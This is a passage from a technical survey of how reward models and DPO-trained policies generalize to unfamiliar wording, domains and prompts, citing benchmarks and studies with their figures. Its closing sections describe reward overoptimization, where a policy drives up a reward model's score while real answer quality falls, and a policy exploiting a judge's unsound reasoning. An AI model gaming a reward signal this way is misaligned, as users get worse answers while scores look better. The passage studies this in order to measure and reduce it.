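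The exceptions came when the same small model was trained on Arena conversations. Its implicit reward then did about one point better than the explicit reward on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. It also led by 60.1% to 56.3% on RewardBench, a widely used public test of chat, safety and reasoning pairs, mostly because of the reasoning pairs. After training on either of the other two datasets, the explicit reward led on RewardBench by about six points or more.

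### New words and new domains

Razin and colleagues, who showed that a model can recognize Hamiltonian cycles without producing any, looked for the cause of this gap in the same paper. In their simplest experiment, they trained four small language models on 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed, using "yes" or "sure", and the dispreferred ones disagreed, using "no" or "never". Both kinds of reward ranked every pair correctly on 40 new prompts, as long as the responses kept the same wording.

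The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "absolutely" and "nope". The explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit reward had ranked every pair correctly on new prompts with the original responses, but its accuracy fell to 1.9% on the paraphrases, where it almost always favoured disagreement.

The two rewards differ in what they compute. An explicit reward model turns the hidden embedding of the whole prompt and response into a single number. If the embeddings stay fixed, one training step changes an unseen response's reward in proportion to

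⟨h(unseen), h(preferred) − h(dispreferred)⟩

where h is the hidden embedding and the angle brackets denote an inner product. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so "certainly" can gain from a pair in which the preferred response was "yes".

The implicit reward depends on the probability of every token. For each position in the unseen response and each position in a training response, the inner product of the embeddings has a coefficient:

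(1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0) − P(unseen token in the training context) − P(training token in the unseen context) + overlap

The overlap is the inner product of the two contexts' next-token distributions. If "yes" and "certainly" each have a probability of 50% in both contexts, the overlap is 0.5. The coefficient for "yes" with "yes" is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5, and for "certainly" with "yes" it is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. Raising the probability of "yes" therefore lowers that of its synonym, because only one of the two words can fill the same place in the answer.

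Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token responses and fixed embeddings, the implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens with exactly chance accuracy, however long training lasts. An explicit reward can rank them correctly if the embeddings are well organized. This doesn't contradict Im and Li's guarantee for new prompts, because that guarantee assumes the test answers use the same tokens as the training answers.

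The larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and allowed training to change their embeddings. The researchers trained them on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions. For some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the chat responses.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
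|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
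| Mathematics | Chat, original wording | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit reward did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. On new subjects, the implicit reward usually did as well or better. After chat training, the implicit reward did better in 13 of 18 comparisons on code, one for each combination of model and random seed, and the two rewards were within one percentage point of each other in the other five. Training on mathematics didn't help either reward rank chat answers.

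The common claim that DPO generalizes worse than a reward model is therefore well supported when familiar content appears in new words, but the evidence is mixed when the subject changes. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards sometimes do better on new domains, and they leave open why. Lin and colleagues found the opposite in one comparable case. After training on UltraFeedback, their 2-billion-parameter model's explicit reward ranked 83.0% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly, against 71.7% for the implicit reward. They trained on far more pairs than Razin and colleagues did, which may explain the difference. Both papers measure how rewards rank answers, so neither settles whether the answers a DPO policy writes get worse on new prompts.

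### Changing the wording but not the meaning

Explicit rewards are more robust to rewording, but it still affects them. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. Others are stranger, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks or adding the comment "# bad" to each line of correct code. They tested ten leading reward models, and accuracy dropped substantially across model types and sizes, in many cases below chance.

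The ranking of the models changed too. Of the seven that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

RewardBench's mathematics pairs are flawed because the correct solution always gives the final answer in a typeset box, while the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The format may therefore account for some of the implicit reward's 22-point lead on RewardBench mathematics in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but not for its lead on code.

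The adversarial changes are a poor guide to ordinary use, where nobody labels correct code as bad. Paraphrases matter more because users often phrase the same request in different ways. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, paraphrasing alone lowered ranking accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the category.

### Shifts designed to expose shortcuts

An earlier project, GENIES, shows how a reward model can do well on distant subjects for the wrong reasons. Clymer and colleagues built 69 combinations of training and test data and tested mainly LLaMA-30B, an early open model. In some combinations, the test data differed greatly from the training data. A reward model trained to judge Python programs ranked 84% of answers to questions about US history correctly, and one trained on easy visual puzzles reached 75% on much harder ones.

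In other combinations, following the instruction conflicted with habits that usually go with it. One prompt told the model not to answer in capitals, even though it would receive $100 for using them. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often favoured the disobedient answer in such cases. They also favoured accurate answers when the prompt asked for inaccurate ones. Larger models did better on the distant subjects but, on average, no better on these conflicts.

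The researchers compared each reward model with a simple rule that chooses the response to which the original language model gave the higher probability per token. The reward models agreed with this rule on 70% of test pairs, more often than they agreed with the correct ranking (66%). On test sets where the rule did badly, the reward model usually did too (r = 0.7).

An explicit reward model's loss contains no response probabilities, so this isn't a direct effect of the objective. Clymer and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the rule as a shortcut from training pairs in which the better response was also the more probable one, but found only weak evidence for this. They suggest instead that features common in pretraining text, such as the voice of a helpful, agreeable person, are easier for a reward model to learn. If so, how common a feature was in pretraining text influences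 what a reward model learns from a comparison, even when the model never computes a probability.

### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Public benchmarks now test many reward models on the same pairs of responses. These benchmarks don't control what each model trained on, so a high score is weaker evidence of generalization than the experiments above.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by requiring the reward model to pick the one good response out of four, which lowers the chance level to 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored lowest, at 66.3%, on precise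 instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

Picking the best of four responses is harder than picking the better of two partly because the best response must win three comparisons. A reward model that is right on 90% of separate pairs would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report newer scores in *R-Align* for generative reward models, language models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. They used pairs of responses from three benchmarks, so their RewardBench 2 scores are not comparable with those above. They also checked whether the reasons behind each correct choice matched a reference explanation. The last column gives the share of correct choices on HelpSteer3 whose reasons did not match.

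| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 (pairs) | PPE-Preference | Correct choice, mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 93.1% | 68.7% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 90.1% | 69.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 92.0% | 62.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 chat | 77.5% | 93.4% | 66.6% | 20.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% | 40.0% |
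| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 72.8% | 85.3% | 60.4% | 44.8% |

A 4-billion-parameter model comes within ten points of the best score on every benchmark. On PPE-Preference, which uses human preferences, all scores in the table are between 60% and 70%, and Gemini 3 Pro does worse than its predecessor. Disagreement among people may be limiting these scores, but the table doesn't include the measure of their agreement needed to confirm this.

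The models differ much more clearly in the reasons they give. In one of the paper's examples, someone describes freezing during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro's very low figure calls for some caution because it also wrote the reference explanations and checked the matches.

### Training for better transfer

Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models more robust by penalizing any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. For a response y with a human rating s and a paraphrase y′, the loss is

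(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

with α = 10 in the main experiments. Training used only paraphrases, but the benefit extended to typos, misleading comments and other changes.

| RewardBench category | Standard, original pairs | Standard, altered pairs | With penalty, original pairs | With penalty, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
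| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in both chat categories, but partly because accuracy on the unaltered pairs was lower to begin with. Accuracy on altered pairs rose by three to four points in three categories and fell by two points in safety, which the training data didn't explicitly cover.

Lai and colleagues instead reward a judge during training only when its choice is correct and its reasons match the reference. Compared with rewarding correct choices alone, this cut mismatched reasons on HelpSteer3 from 46.9% to 29.2% for a 14-billion-parameter judge. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 75.5% to 76.3%.

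Meta-learning targets new domains more directly. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) uses it to train one reward model across several domains. In each round, the algorithm picks a domain and fine-tunes a policy on example answers from it, giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. It then checks whether the policy's probabilities rank that domain's preference pairs correctly, and adjusts the reward model to improve the ranking. Applying the trained reward model to a new domain requires example answers but no preference pairs.

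Jia tested the method on product reviews, holding out one of four categories at a time, and on Reddit questions, holding out three of 18 subject areas at a time. Ranking by the policy's own length-adjusted probability was 86% accurate on held-out review categories and 75% accurate on held-out question areas, well above the alternatives. Jia also had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers to the Reddit questions with the answers that people had preferred. Averaged over the six splits, the win rate was 67% with the meta-learned reward, 60% for the best PPO baseline, 57% for DPO and 55% for SFT.

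The fairest comparison is with that PPO baseline, which also used example answers from the new domain during reinforcement learning. The seven-point gain is encouraging, but it was measured on Flan-T5 XXL, an older model, and positive product reviews are an easy target.

Other approaches have had less success. Clymer and colleagues tried scoring responses by their position along a single direction in the model's internal activations. On the 15 hardest GENIES combinations, the best such method beat ordinary fine-tuning on average but was close to chance or worse on six.

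### Does better ranking give a better policy?

Developers use reward models mostly to train a policy or select its answers, and higher ranking accuracy sometimes helps with this. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model wrote eight answers per prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst as a new preference pair. They tested the results on AlpacaEval, which compares answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length. The win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, which had ranked unfamiliar pairs more accurately, and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

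Wu and colleagues found that the reward model trained with the paraphrase penalty was less accurate on the original RewardBench pairs, in all four categories, than the one trained without it. But when they used each model to pick the best of 64 answers, either as the final response or as fine-tuning data, a judge preferred the results from the model trained with the penalty in up to 59% of cases. Except in safety, accuracy on the altered pairs was a better guide than accuracy on the original pairs to which reward model would produce better results.

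Larger comparisons suggest that the choice of test pairs matters a great deal. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, accounted for more than 60% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, accounted for less than 10%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

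*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports less encouraging figures. It ranks reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the results of using them in PPO. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.37 for its own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives. With best-of-N selection instead of PPO, the correlations were 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for both alternatives. All these values are multiples of 1/35, which is consistent with a comparison of six reward models. With six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even the highest of these could easily be due to chance.

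Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward differences. Two reward models can order every pair identically even if one gives nearly equal scores to good and bad answers. Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that small differences slow policy-gradient training. In their experiments, explicit reward models produced larger differences than implicit ones after adjusting for scale, even on new domains where the explicit models ranked pairs less accurately.

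Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results but were only a helpful signal for PPO. In best-of-N selection, the reward model scores only the kinds of answers the policy already writes, whereas PPO changes those answers, which makes overoptimization possible. They also found that PPO can do significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so the top reward model on a benchmark may be a poor choice for a particular policy.

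Lai and colleagues found two judges with nearly equal accuracy that gave very different results in training. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B score within a point of each other on all three benchmarks in the table. Each was used as the judge in RLHF for the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. They attribute the collapse to RRM-32B's unsound reasoning, which the policy could learn to exploit.

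Model family is another possible explanation, because the successful judge and the policy are both Qwen3 models. The R-Align experiments are a better test, since the competing judges start from the same Qwen3 model and differ in whether training also checked their reasons. The judges whose reasons were checked produced consistently better policies, although at 14 billion parameters the two kinds of judge differed by less than a point in accuracy on HelpSteer3 and tied on PPE-Preference.

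## Tests of written answers on unseen prompts

Ranking tests require only a choice between finished answers. Users read what the model itself writes, so researchers also collect its answers to unseen prompts and have people or another model judge them.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an influential early test from OpenAI. The researchers collected about 64,800 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, fitted reward models to them, and used PPO to train policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised fine-tuned model ten times its size.

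The researchers then tested the policies, without further training, on news articles more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains that pretraining had included news, but all the human data came from Reddit. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the RLHF policies' summaries well above those of SFT models trained on Reddit. The larger policy scored close to a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its summaries were much shorter. At equal length, people rated its summaries above the human-written references.

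Beating those references is weak evidence, because the same labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary. The advantage over SFT on Reddit is stronger evidence, but the RLHF policies benefited from thousands of hours of extra human labour. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations for the SFT models, so some of the gain may come from the additional human data rather than the method.

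The reward models also transferred. The larger one agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news pairs, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). It could still improve. If every pair divides annotators in the same ratio, 66.9% agreement between labellers means that a reward model could agree with them at most 79% of the time.

The SFT model's probabilities were a much poorer guide to summary quality than the reward model's scores. When both summaries came from an RLHF policy, people preferred the one to which the SFT model gave a higher probability in at most half the cases. The reward model still predicted their preference 62% of the time.

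### Better answers, less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, repeated the test with LLaMA 7B, training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on news articles. They compared SFT alone, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16, which samples 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. GPT-4 judged each summary against a human-written reference.

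Best-of-16 came first, RLHF second and SFT third on both Reddit and news. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF's advantage over SFT stayed about the same. The reward model's ranking accuracy fell from 75.8% on Reddit to 71.6% on news. Annotators agreed with each other about 70% of the time on Reddit and 66% on news, which implies accuracy ceilings of roughly 82% and 78% by the same calculation as before. The ceiling fell almost as much as the accuracy did, which supports Kirk and colleagues' view that the reward model may not really have been worse at ranking on news.

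This also explains why best-of-16 got worse by exactly as much as SFT. It can only select from answers that the SFT model writes, and it makes no answer more than 16 times as likely as the SFT model does.

A small check with people makes the news result less certain. Two labellers each judged 25 inputs per test set, for both policies:

| Test | Policy | Win rate over reference, GPT-4 | Win rate over reference, people |
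|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | SFT | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit | RLHF | 40% | 48% |
| News | SFT | 8% | 30% |
| News | RLHF | 24% | 30% |

On news, RLHF's win rate was three times SFT's when GPT-4 judged the answers, but human judges saw no difference. The human comparison used only 25 inputs, so each figure has a standard error of up to ten percentage points and a real advantage can't be ruled out. Still, the evidence for an advantage on news comes largely from GPT-4's judgement.

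The results were clearer for instruction-following, where Kirk and colleagues tested existing models trained on machine-written instructions. RLHF beat best-of-16 and SFT on new instructions of the same kind, on AlpacaEval's more varied requests, and on instructions with several steps, such as sorting five emotions into two groups and then explaining each choice. In comparisons with reference answers, all three methods generalized equally well to AlpacaEval, but RLHF's performance dropped much less than the others' on the multi-step instructions. This is the paper's best evidence that RLHF helps more as prompts become less familiar, although it comes from one dataset and one set of models.

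Further experiments used OPT, an older family of models, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained models on short posts and tested them on long ones, trained on negative posts and tested on positive ones, and trained on one Reddit forum and tested on the rest. Averaged over these splits, best-of-N did best at the largest size, followed by RLHF and then SFT. A separately trained reward model scored the answers, which may favour methods that optimize a similar reward.

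Theory offers some support for such transfer. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the policy's error, assuming linear rewards and data that cover the relevant features. The bound halves when the number of examples quadruples, but it doesn't show how RLHF compares with SFT.

RLHF also made the summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. RLHF's summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT's in wording and meaning, with no clear difference in contradictions. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, so the policy had drifted towards a common style regardless of the input. Best-of-16 also used a reward model but didn't cause this drift,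 so reinforcement learning must be at least part of the cause.

In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty reduced both variety and quality, although in theory it should restore variety by holding the policy closer to the SFT model. The theoretical optimum is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the penalty coefficient β in a real training run.

### Whose responses go into the pairs

Developers who use DPO must decide which model writes the training responses. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) tried three sources of responses for a 7-billion-parameter model and compared each result with the starting SFT model across ten types of task.

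| Responses in the pairs | Number of pairs | Passes over the data | Win rate over SFT model | Task types that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not from this model | About 200,000 | 1 | 57% | Some |
| Filtered by perplexity | About 380,000 | 2 | 64% | 2, slightly |
| The model's own | About 11,000 | 6 | 64% | None |

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 4 means that the average token was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. For each type of task, Kutalev and Markoff found the perplexity below which 95% of the model's own answers fell. They then searched existing datasets for pairs in which both responses fell below that threshold. In effect, this filter removes responses with a very low base frequency, after adjusting for length.

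Training on the model's own (on-policy) responses achieved the same win rate as training on off-policy responses, with about a thirty-fifth of the data. On-policy data may not explain the whole difference, because three people labelled each on-policy pair and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. The learning rates and the number of passes over the data also differed. A cleaner test would have the same annotators label equal numbers of on-policy and off-policy pairs, then train on each set in the same way.

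Kutalev and Markoff's reward model shows why the source of the responses matters for RLHF as well. They trained it on other models' responses, then tested it on responses from their own SFT model. The table gives its ranking accuracy by reward, averaged over the ten types of task:

| Test pairs | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training pairs | 80% | 67% |
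| The SFT model's own responses | 66% | 46% |

On the responses that mattered for training, the reward model did worse than chance when people preferred the shorter one. PPO still raised the average reward steadily. The trained policy improved on some types of task and got worse on others. Kutalev and Markoff attribute this to the reward model being weak at scoring answers from the model being trained.

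They also used DPO to train the model not to repeat the same text over and over. They paired normal answers with repetitive ones, kept about 7,000 pairs that passed the perplexity filter, and tested the model on requests that tend to trigger repetition. Repetition fell from 11.7% of answers to 3.6%, and endless loops fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. In a 29-billion-parameter model, repetition fell from 20.4% to 8.7% and endless loops fell from 9.4% to 2.4%. These models already produced both repetitive and normal answers fairly often, whereas Menezes and colleagues had tried to teach their model refusals that it almost never wrote.

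Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, cite experiments by Xu and colleagues in which a mismatch between the training data and the base model hurt DPO more than PPO. Their own experiments suggest that a little on-policy data is enough. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback pairs and replaced some of the data with pairs whose dispreferred response came from the model. With good preferred responses, a 10% share of these pairs raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share gave no further gain (39.2%). With poor preferred responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Truthfulness scores fell by about two points in the setting with good preferred responses, so the improvement there didn't extend to every measure.

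Whether PPO or DPO does better on new prompts is unsettled. PPO did better in Jia's experiments and in Song and colleagues', but results often differ as much between data sources and between training runs as they do between the two methods.

### Good preferred responses or a consistent difference?

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the preferred responses matters most. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, trained the same language model on different combinations of those responses, and averaged three runs of each. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval for training prompts from two public datasets. The SFT model scored 12.7%.

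| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |

On UltraFeedback, using better preferred responses added 10.7 points, while changing the dispreferred responses made a difference of at most 2.9. In another experiment, widening the quality gap between the two while keeping the preferred responses identical added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Raising the quality of the preferred responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7.

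The delta learning hypothesis, also from 2025, appears to contradict this. The hypothesis is that a consistent difference between two weak responses is enough to improve a model. The Olmo 3 pairs don't test this, because a fairly large model wrote the preferred responses.

The mathematics leaves room for both claims. Pukdee and colleagues' log-ratio reward for independent draws leads to this ideal policy, which Pan and colleagues also derive:

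π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and dispreferred responses. Suppose answers are either good or poor, and the reference model writes good ones 60% of the time. The preferred responses are weak and only 30% of them are good. At β = 1, the result depends on what stands against them:

| Good answers among dispreferred responses | Good answers from ideal policy |
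|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 60% | 30% |

In the top row, good answers are three times as common among preferred responses as among dispreferred ones. The policy learns to favour good answers, and its outputs end up far better than both the preferred and dispreferred responses. Imitating the preferred responses would have reduced its share of good answers to 30%. In the bottom row, the dispreferred responses are as good as the reference model's own answers, and training with the same preferred responses makes the policy much worse.

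Pan and colleagues' claim that preferred responses set a ceiling matches the bottom row. When the dispreferred responses come from the reference model and β is 1, the formula gives exactly the distribution of the preferred responses. The ceiling disappears when the preferred and dispreferred responses are both weak but differ consistently in quality.

The paper's results give some support for training on weak pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on the two lowest grades raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. But on Open Assistant 2, such pairs lowered the score for following precise instructions from 74.3% to 66.5%. The paper doesn't report how the model's own answers would have scored on the same quality scale, so the low-graded responses may still have been better than the model's. Researchers could settle this by grading the model's own answers first, then training only on pairs in which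 both responses are worse.

A related result concerns on-policy dispreferred responses. Pan and colleagues prove that if the preferred responses are fixed, the current policy writes the dispreferred ones, and β is small, DPO is approximately SFT on the preferred responses with a KL penalty. The key step is that raising the log-probability of one's own random samples has no effect on average. Probabilities must add up to one, so

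average of ∇log π(y) over y sampled from π = 0

While margins are small, every pair has an error weight of about one half, so the downward push on the policy's own samples averages out and only the upward push on preferred responses remains. In the experiments, this version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same preferred responses. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

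This applies only when the dispreferred responses are unselected samples. If a judge picks the model's worse answers as the dispreferred ones, the push away from them no longer averages out, because the selection depends on quality.

### Prompt variety and the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning

Two studies trace much of the generalization gap between SFT and reinforcement learning to the training data, although the common view is that SFT memorizes that data and reinforcement learning generalizes. Both studies use tasks whose answers a program can check instead of preference pairs.

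In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on small grids with one box and the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". Some tests renamed the moves in the prompt, using names such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Others used a larger grid with two boxes.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid, two boxes |
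|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT, fixed names, with reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| SFT, varied names, with reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

After SFT with fixed move names, the model failed every puzzle that renamed the moves because it kept using the old names. When the prompt specified numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words, the model solved 93% of the puzzles, so it could still play correctly. An instruction that never changes during training gives no information about the right answer, so the model doesn't learn to use it. Giving the moves random names in each training example removed the problem.

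Results on harder puzzles improved when the training answers included written reasoning, but varying the names didn't help. Results were broadly similar in a card game where players combine numbers to make 24, although reinforcement learning was still better for the Llama model with five cards, at 37% against 23%.

The reasoning examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so SFT was partly copying the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers also picked the best saved version of each model by its average score on these same tests, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

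*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training prompts the same and varies the solutions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve other reasoning tests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one correct solution per problem gave comparable gains in mathematics but did worse on the other tests. Solutions by the reinforcement-trained model transferred better than solutions by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture of 70% solutions from the reinforcement-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B did best.

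The comparison had also been uneven, because reinforcement learning generated eight solutions per problem and SFT used only one. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions brought SFT level with reinforcement learning, and mixing in 10% from Qwen3-14B put it ahead. Larger sets contained more of the rare solution methods, and the researchers believe those methods produce the gains on other subjects.

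Some of the original gap may have had little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The scoring program probably couldn't read many of the model's answers because of their format. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.7%, and part of that gain may have come from putting answers in the expected format.

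The two studies show that a comparison between training methods means little unless the models are trained on equally varied prompts and a similar number of responses. They don't show that SFT could replace preference training for open-ended requests, where no program can select the correct answers.

### A preference that transferred part of the way

Fixed prompts cause a similar problem in preference data. In *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first uses a set of clues to answer a question. Another source then claims the opposite answer is right. The model should change its answer if the source is reliable enough and keep it otherwise.

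Yang and Yeung first used DPO on pairs that trained the model to resist bare pressure and accept testimony, with labels that never depended on whether the source was reliable. As they gave more weight to accepting testimony, the model went from following 0% of reliable sources to following 97%, and from rejecting 85% of worthless sources to rejecting 0%. Before training, it had followed 67% of reliable sources and rejected 52% of worthless ones, so DPO on these pairs removed its partial ability to tell them apart.

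The researchers then added the missing information to the data. Each source came with a stated reliability, r, and the clues implied a probability, p, that the model's first answer was right. The preferred response changed the answer only if r was greater than p. A source with 75% reliability should overturn an answer with a 70% chance of being right but not one with an 80% chance, so no fixed cut-off could work.

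| Training | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| None, with the rule in the prompt | 72% |
| SFT on the preferred responses | 50% |
| DPO | 84% |
| IPO | 86% |

The trained model required more reliability when its first answer was better supported, although it tended to require about ten points too much. SFT failed with the same preferred responses, so lowering the probability of the dispreferred response mattered here, unlike in Pan and colleagues' experiments with unselected samples. It mattered because the dispreferred response carried information about the wrong decision.

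The skill transferred unevenly to new number formats. Every reliability in the training data was a decimal. The model decided correctly 81% of the time when the prompt used percentages, but only 43% of the time when it used counts such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". DPO also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 87% over three runs.

Yang and Yeung also report that 66% of decisions were correct for reliabilities that never appeared in training, such as 0.65 and 0.75, and count this as successful generalization. This is weak evidence, because a model that never changed its answer would be right 62.5% of the time if the test contained equal numbers of every combination of the four new reliabilities and the four levels of p.

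The clearest limit appeared when an independent audit contradicted the source's own claim about its reliability. The trained model followed the audit in 25% of cases, down from 46% before training. It had learned to use the number in the source's testimony, which had always been accurate in training. A dishonest source could therefore manipulate the model by overstating its reliability. Yang and Yeung suggest adding training pairs in which the audit and the claim disagree, which would be the same remedy as varying the names of the moves in Sokoban.

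### When a higher reward means worse answers

The last kind of unfamiliar case comes from the training itself, as optimization leads the policy to write answers that the reward model never learned to judge. Stiennon and colleagues plotted an early curve of this overoptimization by training several policies against one reward model with different KL penalties and having people compare the policies' summaries with human-written references. People liked the summaries more after light optimization, but with heavier optimization the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's judgements.

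One policy in the series had a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model. Averaged over a 48-token summary, that makes a typical token about 180 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, and the reward model had not been trained on any summaries like these.

A simple example shows how the curve arises. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. One answer in a thousand contains impressive but invented detail, and the reward model gives it a 2 even though its true quality is 0. The policy samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

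| N | Average reward | Average true quality | Flawed answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 | 63% |

Reward rises with N throughout the table, but quality peaks at about N = 32. Quality improves at first because there are more ordinary answers to choose from. Later, additional ordinary answers help little, and the search mostly finds more of the flawed ones.

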